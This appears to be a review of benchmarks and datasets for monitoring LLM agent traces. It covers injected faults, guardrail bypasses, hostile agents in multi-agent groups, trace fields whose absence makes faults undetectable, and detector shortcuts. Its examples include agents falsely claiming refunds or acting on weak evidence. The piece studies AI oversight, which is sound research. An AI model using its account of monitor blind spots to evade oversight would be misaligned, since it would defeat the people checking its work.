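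Natural failures were harder to detect. Thirty runs without injected faults produced 11 failures, and the monitors were worse than chance at telling these from the other runs, with a ROC-AUC between 0.31 and 0.42. They caught one of the three made-up counts and missed all seven runs that stopped without an answer. A five-line check for a missing answer caught all seven. The sample is tiny, and Dubey had turned up the randomness of the model's output, but the results give little reason to assume that monitors that catch injected faults will also catch natural ones.

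A separate simulation tested whether the monitor could save money by calling an LLM judge only for suspicious steps. The result depended on how good the judge was:

| | Assumed judge | Measured judge |
|---|---|---|
| Failures the judge detects | 90% | 55% |
| Normal cases it flags | 2% | 5% |
| Detection kept, compared with judging every step | 82% | 43% |

The measured figures come from Gemini 2.5 Flash on 161 prompts. With these figures, the arrangement still made only 6% as many calls as judging every step, but it no longer kept most of the detection. The 82% and 43% measure only detection. Dubey tested repair in a different experiment, returning agents to an earlier step and telling them which check they had failed. This fixed 45% of 55 wrong runs, compared with 16% when the agents simply tried again.

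The repair experiment used fixed checks instead of the statistical monitor. One check recalculates a total from the tool results and compares it with the agent's answer. On the same runs, the checks caught 60% of failures and flagged none of the 63 normal runs, while the monitor caught 54% and flagged 11. Dubey had written the checks after looking at failures in those runs, so he tested them again on 120 new ones. They caught 54% of failures, again with no false alarms. Such checks work only when the correct result can be recalculated.

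### Can any two results be compared?

| Study | Source of anomalies | Share of test runs that were anomalous | Compared with | Main result | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathak and colleagues | Rules about paths, repeated calls and errors | 62% and 64% | Standard classifiers, outlier detectors and clustering | Accuracy of 98% and 95% for XGBoost, 96% and 90% for SVDD | Release promised after acceptance |
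| Advani | Steps inserted by GPT-5; outside collections of failures | 46%; 100% | LLM judges and outlier detectors | F1 of 0.92; recall of 86% and 92% | Source collections open; no link to altered plans |
| Solomon and colleagues | Staged attacks, hallucinations and biased answers | 50% | LLM judges, a log-reading model and others | Average F1 of 0.75 | Release announced; no link |
| He and colleagues | Staged attacks | Not given | Nothing | Attacks detected in two case studies | Example traces in the appendix |
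| Dubey | Injected faults and a few natural failures | Not given overall; 52% in one dataset | Distance measures, sequence models and an LLM judge | ROC-AUC of 0.79 on the Gemini runs | Code and traces listed for download |

SentinelAgent can't be ranked against any of the others because it has no score. The other four detectors form six pairs.

Trajectory Guard and LumiMAS are the easiest two to compare. Both learned from normal examples and set their thresholds on labelled validation sets, and about half of each main test set was anomalous. Trajectory Guard had an F1 score of 0.92 and LumiMAS 0.75, but this doesn't show that Trajectory Guard is better, because they were tested on different data. Both studies also tried GPT-4o mini as a judge, and it scored 0.92 on Trajectory Guard's altered plans but only 0.57 to 0.85 on the LumiMAS scenarios. The prompts differed, but the gap suggests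 that the altered plans were an easier test.

The IBM study and Trajectory Guard also both tested Isolation Forest, an outlier detector. Its F1 was 0.92 on IBM's stock runs and 0.53 on Trajectory Guard's altered plans, where flagging everything would have scored 0.63. IBM's team gave it counts and timings, whereas Advani gave it an average of the text of all the steps. Either the data or the features could explain the difference, so XGBoost's F1 of 0.98 in the IBM study can't be compared with Trajectory Guard's 0.92.

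IBM's XGBoost detector reached 98% accuracy and LumiMAS reached 75%, but these scores are hard to compare. IBM trained XGBoost on labelled anomalies, and a detector that flagged every run would have scored 62% on IBM's stock data and 50% on the LumiMAS data. Many of IBM's anomalies also contained repeated calls, and counting those is easier than recognizing a false answer.

The results for SVDD and Dubey's monitor are not directly comparable, because SVDD uses totals for the finished run, while Dubey's monitor has to raise an alarm using only the steps so far. SVDD caught 96% of anomalies on the stock runs, with a false-positive rate of 3%. Dubey's monitor caught 54% in the comparison with fixed checks, with a false-positive rate of 17%.

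LumiMAS caught 77% of anomalies on average, more than Dubey's monitor, but its false-positive rate was also higher, at 27% compared with 17%. Lowering a detector's threshold raises both its detection rate and its false-positive rate, so neither result would be clearly better even if both detectors had been tested on the same runs.

Trajectory Guard relies on F1 and recall, while Dubey's study relies mostly on ROC-AUC, so the two have no main measure in common. Converting between these measures would require the score of each run. Similar ROC-AUC values can also hide large differences in practical use. Dubey tested the monitor on two outside collections, AFTraj-2K and ATBench, where its ROC-AUC was 0.75 and 0.78, respectively, but it detected only 5% of the failures in AFTraj-2K and 31% of the unsafe runs in ATBench.

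### Why teams build their own data

Pathak and colleagues made their own data because they knew of no public dataset that covered the failures they wanted to study. Researchers who build their own tasks can also make labelling easier. Ma and colleagues assemble the escape-room puzzles in MAADBench from small tasks with verified answers, so a program can label what each agent does.

Purpose-built data can also fit the application better, which matters because a monitor may learn what is normal for only one version of one agent. When Solomon and colleagues added a weather tool to the trip planner, their detector's false-positive rate rose from 25% to 89%, though rewording one agent's description raised it only to 27%. Dubey calibrated a monitor on one model and used it on another with the same tasks and tools. The monitor's ROC-AUC on the second model was 0.53, close to guessing, but rose to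 0.89 after calibration on that model's runs. A company choosing a monitor for its own agent may therefore learn more from a few hundred of that agent's runs than from a large public benchmark.

Without the IBM runs, outsiders can't check whether counting repeated calls is enough to get a high score, or whether there are 4,275 or 4,725 runs. Advani prints the instructions given to GPT-5, but reusing them would produce different anomalies. Rebuilding the LumiMAS data would take more than 2,000 normal runs for each application, and the new runs would still differ from the originals.

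Of the five papers, only Dubey links to a complete, public version of its purpose-built test set. It lists a code repository and a dataset with every trace, including the label and starting point of each injected fault, so another team could test a new detector on exactly the same runs.

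## Testbeds that plant known faults

Dubey could publish where each fault started because he had injected the faults himself. An experimenter who makes the refund tool time out at step 4 knows what went wrong and where, so no person or LLM judge has to work it out from the trace. The experimenter can also repeat the fault in other runs and give the same faulty trace to every monitor.

Several teams have built testbeds that plant known faults by editing recorded runs, disturbing a system while it works, or adding hostile agents to a simulated group.

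### Editing recorded runs

Liu and colleagues trained and tested TrajAD on TrajBench, a dataset they made by damaging good runs. The runs came from AgentBank, a public collection of expert demonstrations, and covered 13 tasks in reasoning, mathematics, programming, web navigation and embodied AI, where an agent acts in a simulated physical space. The method, called perturb-and-complete, works as follows:

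1. A validator model checks the reasoning in each source run. It kept 34,436 of 37,625.
2. The researchers choose a step, preferably in the middle of the run, and alter it.
3. A language model writes the rest of the run so that it follows from the altered step.
4. The altered run gets the label "anomaly" and the number of the altered step. The source run becomes its normal twin.

In the kettle run, they might alter step 2 so that the agent fetches order 818 instead of 881. The language model would then write new versions of steps 3 to 5, in which the agent offers and pays a refund on someone else's order.

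The edit depends on the type of anomaly. To create a task failure, the researchers insert a flawed thought, a wrong tool or an invalid argument. To create an inefficient run, they add a loop or detour that leaves the outcome unchanged. In the third type, "unwarranted continuation", the agent continues when it should have stopped. To create this, they either remove a required tool and have the agent make up a plan anyway, or insert a message that the task is complete and have the agent ignore it.

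The method produced 31,742 anomalous runs, each paired with a normal twin, for a total of 63,484 runs. Annotators reviewed a sample of 500 and agreed with the labeled anomaly type in 96.2% of cases and the labeled location in 94.5%, so a small share of the planted errors may be mislabeled.

TrajAD is a small Qwen3 model, with 4 billion parameters, that Liu and colleagues trained on these data. They compared it with general-purpose models that had seen none of the labels. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for anomalous runs and the F1 for normal runs:

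| Model | Macro-F1 | Error located and described |
|---|---|---|
| TrajAD | 81.8% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 70.4% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 67.9% | 5.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B, untrained | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Phi-3-Mini, untrained | 30.7% | 3.3% |

A model scores in the last column only if it gives the exact step number and describes the error in words that loosely match the stored description. Liu and colleagues added the description requirement because models in early tests had reached about 71.5% on the step number alone, often without identifying the error. The preference for steps in the middle of a run may have made the step number easier to guess.

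The altered runs may contain another shortcut. A language model wrote everything after the altered step, including the tools' replies, while the normal runs kept their original endings. A detector could do well by recognizing that model's style. Having the same model rewrite the endings of some normal runs would test for this, but Liu and colleagues report no such control. They held out 10% of the runs in each task for testing. Unless they kept twins in the same split, they may have trained TrajAD on one twin and tested it on the other.

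Their transfer experiment doesn't remove these doubts. Liu and colleagues trained a version of TrajAD on four areas and tested it on the fifth, embodied AI. Its Macro-F1 was 83.1%, compared with 83.8% when its training included that area, though it located only 38.3% of the errors instead of 52.5%. They take the small gap in detection as evidence that TrajAD learned general rules for checking a run. But they had damaged the embodied AI runs with the same method as the others, so a detector that had learned the style of the rewritten endings would transfer just as well.

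### Disturbing a running system

In an edited run, no real tool responds to the altered action. A language model might write that the refund tool accepted order 818 when a real refund tool would have refused it. To find out how a system reacts to a fault, researchers have to cause one while the system is running.

Engineers have long planted faults in web services, a practice called chaos engineering. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) uses it to test how well agents cope with failing tools. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test monitors. Its benchmark, AgentChaosBench, tests whether a monitor can tell from a trace which fault occurred and where.

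The benchmark has five applications. One turns questions into database queries, runs them and explains the results. The others write books, produce social media posts, build web pages and evaluate job candidates. Each application has three to five agents and four to nine tools. The agents use two common standards, the Model Context Protocol to call tools and the Agent-to-Agent protocol to call each other.

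Zhang and colleagues planted faults without changing the agents' own code. They placed interceptors, small pieces of code, at the boundaries between the agents and four things they call: tools, models, other agents and guardrails (checks that block requests that break a policy). For each fault, they specified the boundary, the input and call that trigger it, and the change to make. An interceptor might delay a reply, return an error, replace some content or send a task to the wrong agent.

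For each application, the team chose five inputs and ran each one 11 times, once without a fault and once with each type of fault:

5 applications × 5 inputs × 10 faults = 250 faulty traces

5 applications × 5 inputs = 25 clean traces

Every agent used the same model, Qwen3.5-9B, at temperature 0, so the model always picked the most likely next word. Any difference between a faulty run and the clean run of the same input should therefore come from the fault.

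Before release, the researchers removed the injection markers and every field that would give away the answer. They also ran an automated audit that compared each faulty trace with its clean counterpart and looked for the expected sign of the fault. If the sign was missing, they repaired the injection mechanism instead of dropping the case. Slow replies between agents were still hard to see. The interceptor added about 15 seconds, but the recorded time changed by −3 to +26 seconds because the other agent's working time also varied.

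A monitor ranks the ten faults and "no fault" by likelihood. Zhang and colleagues tested five LLMs without any training for the task. The last two columns of the table show how many of the 25 cases had the right fault among the model's first three guesses:

| Planted fault | Sign in the trace | DeepSeek-v4-pro | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool failure | Error on the tool call | 24 | 25 |
| Timeout between agents | Timeout error | 23 | 20 |
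| Slow tool | Delay of about 15 seconds | 11 | 9 |
| Slow reply from another agent | Similar delay, mixed with other work | 7 | 13 |
| Loop | At least three identical calls | 2 | 6 |
| Call sent to the wrong tool | Different tool from the clean run | 3 | 5 |
| Task sent to the wrong agent | Different recipient from the clean run | 10 | 3 |
| Oversized context | Output over 1.3 times the clean run's size | 0 | 1 |
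| Corrupted tool output | Different content from the clean run | 4 | 5 |
| Guardrail bypass | "Pass" for a request that breaks the policy | 1 | 1 |

DeepSeek-v4-pro's first guess at the fault was right in 24.8% of the faulty runs, the best result of the five models. The four Qwen models scored between 13.6% and 19.2%, and random guessing would score 9%. With three guesses, DeepSeek-v4-pro reached 34%, not far above the 27% (3 / 11) expected from a random ranking. It named the right component in 31% of the cases that had one, and got both the fault and the component right in 22%.

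A monitor that notices a slow tool but calls it a timeout gets no credit here, even though it has raised a useful alarm. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many faulty runs each model mistook for normal, so readers can't calculate recall for plain detection from their results. Of the 25 clean runs, Qwen3-14B recognized 24 and DeepSeek-v4-pro 22, which implies false-positive rates of 4% and 12%. With so few clean runs, one more false alarm would add four percentage points.

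Most of DeepSeek-v4-pro's successes came from the two faults that leave an explicit error. Its first three guesses included the correct answer in 47 of the 50 cases with these faults, compared with 38 of the other 200. An ordinary error alert would probably catch all 50 explicit-error cases.

Loops should be almost as easy. Every loop in the benchmark contains at least three identical calls, and the models read a summary of the trace that includes a count of repeated calls. DeepSeek-v4-pro still found only 2 of the 25 loops within its first three guesses. A one-line rule would find all of them, but it might also raise false alarms. In one run of the book-writing application, the software made 1,591 identical calls to check a queue, but the planted fault was an oversized context. Zhang and colleagues leave rule-based monitors to future work. Until someone tests one, the 24.8% describes how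 untrained LLM judges perform and is weak evidence of how hard the benchmark is for other monitors.

In another experiment, the models also received the clean run of the same input. Qwen3-14B then included the correct fault in its first three guesses 10.7 percentage points more often overall. The gains were 55 points for oversized contexts and 35 points for slow tools, since sizes and durations are easy to compare side by side. Recognition of corrupted outputs fell by 5 to 15 points, because a plausible wrong answer doesn't differ from the right one in any consistent way. A company could rarely use this method directly, since it has no clean run of a request a customer just made.

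The clean run didn't help with guardrail bypasses either. Zhang and colleagues explain that the guardrail also returns "pass" in the clean run when the input is harmless. But their audit is supposed to confirm that the guardrail let through a request that breaks the policy, and the same request can't be both harmless and a policy violation. If the input was harmless, overriding the guardrail changed nothing, so the fault label is doubtful and a monitor that reports "no fault" is arguably right.

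### Adding hostile agents to a group

In a multi-agent system, one agent can mislead the others, and a false claim may spread through their messages until the whole group adopts it. An experimenter can test a monitor by adding adversarial agents to a simulated group and checking whether the monitor identifies them. Pablo Mateo-Torrejón and Alfonso Sánchez-Macián do this in GAMMAF, which they designed as a common framework for comparing graph-based monitors. PulseAugur's *Researchers launch Gammaf, an open-source framework for benchmarking LLM multi-agent system security* lists GAMMAF among new research papers.

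*Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) introduces XG-Guard, a monitor of this kind, and criticizes earlier graph monitors for relying mainly on the overall meaning of sentences. XG-Guard also examines individual words and explains its verdicts.

These tests label each agent only with the role the experimenter assigned it. Suppose a hostile agent convinces an honest one that the kettle cost $480, and the honest agent passes the figure on. If a monitor flags the honest agent, the test counts a false positive, but the shop might consider the flag correct because it wants to stop the wrong refund no matter who proposes it.

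### Changing the record instead of the monitor

A monitor can also fail because the trace lacks the information it needs. Researchers study this by varying what the trace contains while keeping the run and the monitor the same. AgentChaosBench includes a simple version of this test. Its median trace is about 108,000 tokens long, so Zhang and colleagues also produced summaries with one line per span. DeepSeek-v4-pro scored 24.8% on the summaries, at a cost of $1.91, and 21.6% on the full traces, at a cost of $16.45. Summarizing the traces caused no apparent loss of useful information.

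The contents of a company's traces depend partly on the conventions its tracing software follows. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI standardize the names of spans and their attributes. AAIF's *Agent observability what to track first* gives the span names as `invoke_agent` for the whole run, `chat` for a model call and `execute_tool` for a tool call. The spans also record token counts and the reason each reply ended. OpenInference extends OpenTelemetry with conventions for model calls, retrieved documents and external tools.

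OpenTelemetry still marked its AI conventions as experimental in mid-2026, and software follows them unevenly. Kovrr's *The three questions every AI telemetry claim should survive* tested five coding agents on the same task and found that between 5% and 100% of each agent's recorded attributes used the standard AI names. One agent recorded its token count as `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` and another as `input_tokens`. A monitor that looks for the first name finds no token count in the second agent's traces and reports no error, so the agent appears normal. Kovrr is a software vendor and this was a single test, but the problem would affect any monitor that reads fields by name.

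Companies also leave information out of traces to save space or protect privacy. AgentTelemetry, a tracing package by Krishna Chaitanya Balusu, adds span types for planning, memory, guardrails and the delegation of work between agents. By default, it stores model names, token counts and costs but not the text of prompts and replies. According to its PyPI page, the package detected all eight types of fault in its tests, including endless retries, runaway costs and replies with no basis in the retrieved documents. The page gives no false-positive rate. Token counts are enough to spot runaway costs, but checking a reply against a document requires text that the package doesn't store by default. LinkedIn, for example, described detailed inspection before launch and leaner traces in production, according to AI Engineer.

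A missing field can make a fault undetectable by any method. A record of tool calls alone, without their times, is the same for a refund with consent and a refund without it. Let x(r) be the record of run r and s the score that a monitor gives to a record. If run a is faulty, run b is normal and their records are identical, then:

x(a) = x(b), so s(x(a)) = s(x(b))

The monitor must flag both runs or neither, unless it decides at random, in which case both have the same chance of being flagged. In a test set made only of such pairs, recall always equals the false-positive rate and ROC-AUC is 0.5. A larger model or more training data would not change this.

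*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) applies the same logic to localization. It uses simulated workflows in which a system has to update one record, such as an order. In a faulty run, one component chooses a reference to the wrong record. Nothing looks wrong until a later component looks up the reference, a tool updates the wrong record, and a final check finds the mismatch. *AgentOps Failure Observability* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, the internet standards body, would call the final check an exposure event because it reveals a defect that began earlier.

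The dataset has 96 clean traces and 108 pairs of faulty ones. Both traces in a pair end in the same failure, but the wrong choice comes from a different component in each. Five LLMs had to report whether a fault had occurred and name the step where it began.

With the full trace, the models detected almost every fault and named the right step in 33.8% to 97.2% of the faulty runs. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did best, and Qwen 3.7 Max did worst. Zhu and Pu then kept only the fields with a direct equivalent in OpenTelemetry or OpenInference. Detection F1 was still at least 99.5%, but no model named the right step in more than 0.5% of cases.

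Zhu and Pu used the same cautious selection of fields for both standards, so they in effect ran one test, and a company can record more than those fields. The result therefore doesn't show that either standard is unfit for diagnosis. The near-perfect detection is less impressive than it looks, because the final check has already found the failure and the model only has to read the result. Many companies have no such check. AWS lists task success among the signals that traces may not capture unless a team adds them.

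In a second experiment, Zhu and Pu sorted the contents of the trace into seven groups and removed some of them. The accuracy range covers the same five models on 144 faulty runs:

| Contents of the trace | Right step named |
|---|---|
| Everything | 40% to 100% |
| Everything except the components' decisions | 0% |
| Everything except the links from references to records | 9% to 66% |
| Everything except tool inputs, outputs and state changes | 81% to 100% |
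| Only identities, decisions, links and the evidence from the final check | 86% to 100% |
| Only tool data, the evidence from the final check and the final status | 0% |

Removing the decisions makes the two traces in each pair identical, character for character. Any method must then give the same answer to both, and since they have different origins, at most one answer can be right. If p₁ and p₂ are the chances that a method names the true origin of each:

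average accuracy = (p₁ + p₂) / 2 ≤ 0.5

The missing field kept the models from doing well. They scored 0% rather than closer to 50% because they nearly always attributed the fault to the step where the wrong reference took effect, which is where the symptom was visible.

Four of the five models did as well or better when they weren't given the tool inputs, outputs and state changes, which mostly describe what happened after the mistake.

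When a trace fits two origins equally well, the correct answer is that the evidence is insufficient. Zhu and Pu instructed models to say so in such cases and tested them on pairs of identical but detailed traces. Claude Opus 5 named a single origin in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4%, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in all of them. Prompting the models to rule out other origins first lowered the rate to 0% for Claude Opus 5, 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 38.9% for GPT-5.5, but made no difference to the other two. It also raised the share of answerable cases that GPT-5.6 Sol declined from 24.3% to 34.0%. A benchmark in which the correct answer is always a location would reward models that guess.

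### How planted faults differ from real ones

An experiment like this requires control over the fault, because nobody could collect 108 pairs of natural failures that differ only in where they began. Control also makes the test easy to repeat. Zhu and Pu generated a fresh set of 216 traces, and each model's accuracy with the full trace changed by less than five points. They then built a small set with another kind of fault, in which a component accepts evidence it should have questioned. GPT-5.6 Sol found the origin in 92% of those cases with the full trace and in none of them without the decisions.

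But the same control can make the faults too obvious. The audit in AgentChaosBench requires a visible sign for nearly every fault. Zhang and colleagues repaired the cases that failed instead of dropping them, because dropping them would have left only the easy ones. But repairing them has a similar effect, since a fault that left no sign now leaves one. For example, the interceptor creates a loop by repeating one call with fixed arguments, so that the loop is plain to see and the rest of the run stays stable. A real agent that is stuck might reword its search each time, and the rule about identical calls would miss it.

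The experimenter also decides how common each fault is. AgentChaosBench has 25 cases of each type, so the two types with explicit errors make up 20% of the faulty runs. In that mix, DeepSeek-v4-pro has the right fault among its first three guesses 34% of the time. If explicit errors made up half of a company's faults and the other types stayed in equal proportion, the same model would score about 57%:

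0.5 × 47/50 + 0.5 × 38/200 = 0.565

The mix of faults can also change which monitor scores higher. Qwen3-14B slightly outscores DeepSeek-v4-pro on this measure, with 88 cases against 85. It does better on loops and slow replies, while DeepSeek-v4-pro does better on tasks sent to the wrong agent. A company whose agents often misdirect tasks would therefore rank DeepSeek-v4-pro higher. Results for each type of fault are more useful than the average if the company knows roughly which faults it faces.

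Faulty runs make up 91% of AgentChaosBench, so a monitor that flagged everything would have 91% precision. An evaluator can correct for this by reporting the false-positive rate separately, but the lack of variety in the normal runs is harder to correct. All 275 traces come from 25 inputs and one 9-billion-parameter model at temperature 0. Real agents vary more from run to run, which would make a delay or an unusually long output harder to tell from ordinary behaviour. A stronger model might also respond differently to the same fault, for instance by noticing a corrupted result and calling the tool again. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have yet to test other models in the applications, and that real systems mix faults and change over time.

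Zhu and Pu also tested their five models on 218 natural failures from TraceElephant, a public collection. With full traces, the models named the decisive step in 9.6% to 24.3% of these cases, compared with 33.8% to 97.2% on the planted faults. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to perfect on the planted faults, but each found less than a quarter of the natural ones. Planting may explain the gap, but the tasks also differed and Zhu and Pu shortened the longest requests, which may have contributed.

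## Recorded runs labelled for errors nobody planted

Zhu and Pu's models did much worse on natural failures than on planted ones, which is a good reason to test monitors on runs where agents made their own mistakes. Nobody knows in advance what went wrong in such a run, so a person or a model has to read the trace afterwards and decide. A detector's score then depends on those decisions.

### Collections of failed runs

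Cemri and colleagues published MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, in 2025. According to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), experts identified 14 types of failure by reading traces, and an LLM judge then applied the taxonomy on a larger scale. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that the collection contains 1,642 traces from seven agent frameworks.

The 14 types form three groups. In the kettle refund, instructions that never mention consent would be a specification issue. If one agent looks up order 881 and another refunds order 818, the agents are misaligned. If the last agent closes the case without comparing the refund with the order, verification has failed. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the groups' shares of failures as 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%, but these come from "200+ traces", so they may not hold for all 1,642. The shares also don't show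 how often agents fail, because they leave out successful runs.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that MAST's labels give the type of failure but not the step, so they can't be used to test localization. Two other collections can, and one is *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), a set of 148 long traces from established agent benchmarks in which people marked errors using a formal taxonomy. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% in May 2025, though current models may do much better.

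Who&When, the collection behind the formal definition of an anomaly quoted earlier, comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* It has 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems, each labelled with the agent responsible and the decisive step. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) reports that experts settled the labels over several rounds until they agreed. CaptainAgent, a program that assembles teams of agents, built 126 of the systems, which contributed one run each. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One. A detector that must learn what is normal for one particular agent can't use most of Who&When, because it has only one failed run from each CaptainAgent system.

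The best method that Zhang, Yin and colleagues tried identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. *AgenTracer* later introduced a model with 8 billion parameters that beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on Who&When by up to 18.18%. The model's training data came partly from injected faults, so planted errors can help train a detector for natural ones even if they make a poor test. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet are now old models, and CatchBench has newer scores for LLM judges on the same runs.

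| Collection | Size | Origin of the errors | Who labelled them | What a monitor can be tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | 1,642 traces | Agents' own | Experts devised the types; an LLM applied them | Naming the type of failure |
| TRAIL | 148 traces | Agents' own | People | Finding and classifying errors |
| Who&When | 184 failed runs | Agents' own | Experts, by consensus | Naming the agent and step |
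| Who&When Pro | 12,326 failed runs | Injected | The injection supplies the label | Naming the agent, step and type of error |
| OpenClawBench | 31,264 runs | Agents' own | An LLM; people checked 440 runs | Telling anomalous runs from normal ones, and naming the type and first harmful step |

### Who&When Pro contains no natural failures

Despite its name, Who&When Pro belongs with the testbeds that plant known faults, not with Who&When. *Who&When Pro* describes how its builders exactly replayed the beginning of a successful run and then injected a failure. *ReCast* (2026) adds that they kept a run only if the injection turned success into failure. They produced all 12,326 runs, across text, images and video, this way.

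Planting errors gives firm labels, but it may also leave traces that make the errors easy to find. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested for this with a simple classifier that scores each step by its words and never compares one step with another. It picked the faulty step in all 311 runs by ALFAgent, an agent playing a text game, although a classifier that looks at steps separately should miss many errors. In one run, the agent says a book is ready to be placed, and only an earlier step shows that it never found the book. The words the classifier relied on most in the ALFAgent runs included "already", "so" and "now". On 3,276 runs from another framework, smolagents, it was right 95.2% of the time when it read only the agent's reasoning.

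The ALFAgent runs contain an even simpler shortcut. The builders injected each error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step, and the steps after it contain no reasoning text. Choosing the last step with reasoning text therefore finds the injected error in 310 of 311 runs.

Xu and Gao then trained small models on the ALFAgent labels. These models found 99.7% to 100% of the errors, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1 without this training. When the researchers filled the empty reasoning fields with plausible text and left the errors in place, the trained models' detection rates fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while GPT-4.1's fell by about 4. The trained models had largely learned to detect where the reasoning stopped, so a leaderboard based on the original runs would have overstated their ability to find errors relative to GPT-4.1.

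These results are for only one agent. Still, *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out all the single-agent runs in Who&When Pro because scores on them are "nearly saturated", and shortcuts of this kind could be one reason the scores are so high.

AFTraj, which mixes injected errors with natural failures, allows a more direct comparison. A method reads a run turn by turn and raises an alarm when it thinks something has gone wrong, and it is right if the first alarm falls on the first faulty turn. Xu and Gao report these shares of correct first alarms:

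| Method | 108 injected errors | 55 natural failures | All 163 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier that reads one turn at a time | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
| Classifier trained on the internal states of Qwen3-8B | 77.8% | 30.9% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% | 60.7% |

The word classifier and GPT-4.1 tie overall only because two-thirds of the errors happen to be injected. First place also depends on this share, because the classifier trained on internal states beats DeepSeek V4 Pro only if injected errors make up more than 63.0% of the test. They make up 66.3%.

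The type of task may explain part of this. Every coding failure in the test is injected, while most failures in tool-using tasks are natural. Among the 68 failures in tool-using tasks, the word classifier's advantage on injected errors shrinks from 45.7 points to 12.5, and with so few cases the true difference could be zero. A larger comparison within that type of task gives better evidence that injection leaves clues in the wording. On 148 injected errors, a classifier using the words of each turn found 64.2%, while one using only features such as the turn's position and length found 44.6%. On 320 natural failures, using the words gave no advantage (58.1% against 63.1%).

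### What a collection of failures cannot measure

Who&When and Who&When Pro contain only failed runs. They suit localization, which means finding where a failed run went wrong. But they can't be used to measure a false-positive rate, which is the share of normal runs that a monitor flags. Precision is uninformative too, because every flagged run is a failed one, so any monitor that flags at least one run scores 100%.

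A tool that scores well on localization can therefore still perform badly in use. Suppose the shop from the earlier example buys a tool that names the right step in 60% of failed runs, and applies it to all 1,000 runs the shop reviewed, of which 100 were anomalous. If the tool always names a step, as these benchmarks require, it will find the right one in 60 of the anomalous runs. It will also name a step in each of the 900 normal runs, so only 60 of its 1,000 reports, or 6%, will be right.

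In a failed run, the steps other than the error can't simply be counted as normal. If the agent fetches the wrong order at step 2, steps 3 to 5 carry the mistake forward, so a monitor that flags the wrong payment at step 4 has hardly raised a false alarm. The steps before the error are cleaner, but they cover only the beginnings of runs that later failed.

Another option is to take successful runs from elsewhere. These may differ from the failed runs in their tasks, agents or log format, and a detector can then separate the two groups using those differences, without recognizing any errors.

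*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) collected 103 successful runs and 100 failed ones from the same tool-use benchmark, MCP-Atlas. It removed 12 failures that the agent hadn't caused and labelled the faulty steps in the other 88 by hand. It trained on all the successes and tested only on the failures. Holding back 20 or 30 successes for the test would have given a rough false-positive rate.

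Even a score for localization can reward blaming every agent. In Aegis, the task is to identify which agents in a conversation were at fault. Xu and Gao found that blaming every agent every time gave an F1 of 49.2%, with all the verdicts pooled, against 50.0% for GPT-4.1. The two differed far more in how often they named exactly the right set of agents, which was 1.5% of conversations for blaming everyone and 20.7% for GPT-4.1.

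### How OpenClawBench labels its runs

OpenClawBench includes normal runs, so it can measure false alarms. Its lead author, Yibing Liu, also led the work on TrajAD, but this time the team planted no errors. They had OpenClaw, an agent framework, carry out tasks from BFCL using six open models: DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.5-Air, GPT-OSS-20B and three versions of Qwen. Each model produced between 5,017 and 5,251 runs.

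Before labelling, a script gave each run a risk score by counting features such as errors, signs of uncertainty and changes to files. The labelling scheme, FullTax, then has four stages:

1. Triage picks out runs that deserve a closer look. It is meant to let through too many rather than too few.
2. A decision on whether the run is anomalous, and of which type, must cite evidence from particular steps.
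3. A further pass records where the anomaly begins and ends, how severe it is and whether the agent could have recovered.
4. A final check looks for contradictions, such as a type that doesn't match the cited evidence.

After these stages, 29,884 labels were unchanged, 514 needed small repairs and 866 remained unresolved. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then labelled the runs again in a single pass to produce the data for training and testing detectors. The team kept 26,503 runs that the model had labelled with high confidence and set aside 2,646 of them for testing. These labels are silver because a model produced them and people checked only a sample.

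In all five types of anomaly, the agent commits itself too soon or on too little evidence. The examples below adapt them to the kettle refund. The last two columns cover the test set. A run counts as flagged if the team's own detector classified it as anomalous, whatever type it assigned.

| Type | In the kettle run | Runs with this label | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment beyond its abilities | The agent has no working refund tool but says the money is on its way | 202 | 188 |
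| Change despite unresolved ambiguity | The customer bought two kettles, and the agent refunds one without asking which broke | 134 | 97 |
| Commitment on weak evidence | The agent guesses from an old message that the customer paid by card | 33 | 17 |
| Premature outside change | The agent starts the refund before it has looked at the order | 12 | 8 |
| Ignored error | The order lookup fails and the agent issues the refund anyway | 10 | 8 |

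The first two types make up 86% of the anomalies, so a detector's overall score mostly reflects how well it finds those. The team's detector never correctly classified an anomaly of either of the last two types.

### How many passing runs were anomalous?

The best-known result from *OpenClawBench* is that 2,904 of the 31,135 runs that passed their task check (9.33%) were still anomalous. The paper calls this the outcome-process gap. Among passing runs with a high risk score, 1,765 of 1,904 (92.70%) were anomalous.

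The second figure may overstate how well the score predicts anomalies, because the labelling model was given each run's risk level along with the trace, and a high score may have made it more likely to find an anomaly. Among all the other passing runs, the share was 3.9% (1,139 of 29,231).

People checked labels from the later, single-pass stage. Two of the project's own researchers each labelled 300 test runs without seeing the silver labels or each other's answers, then settled their disagreements. The silver labels matched the final human labels on 280 of the 300, or 93.3%:

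| | Humans: anomalous | Humans: normal |
|---|---|---|
| Silver label: anomalous | 25 | 20 |
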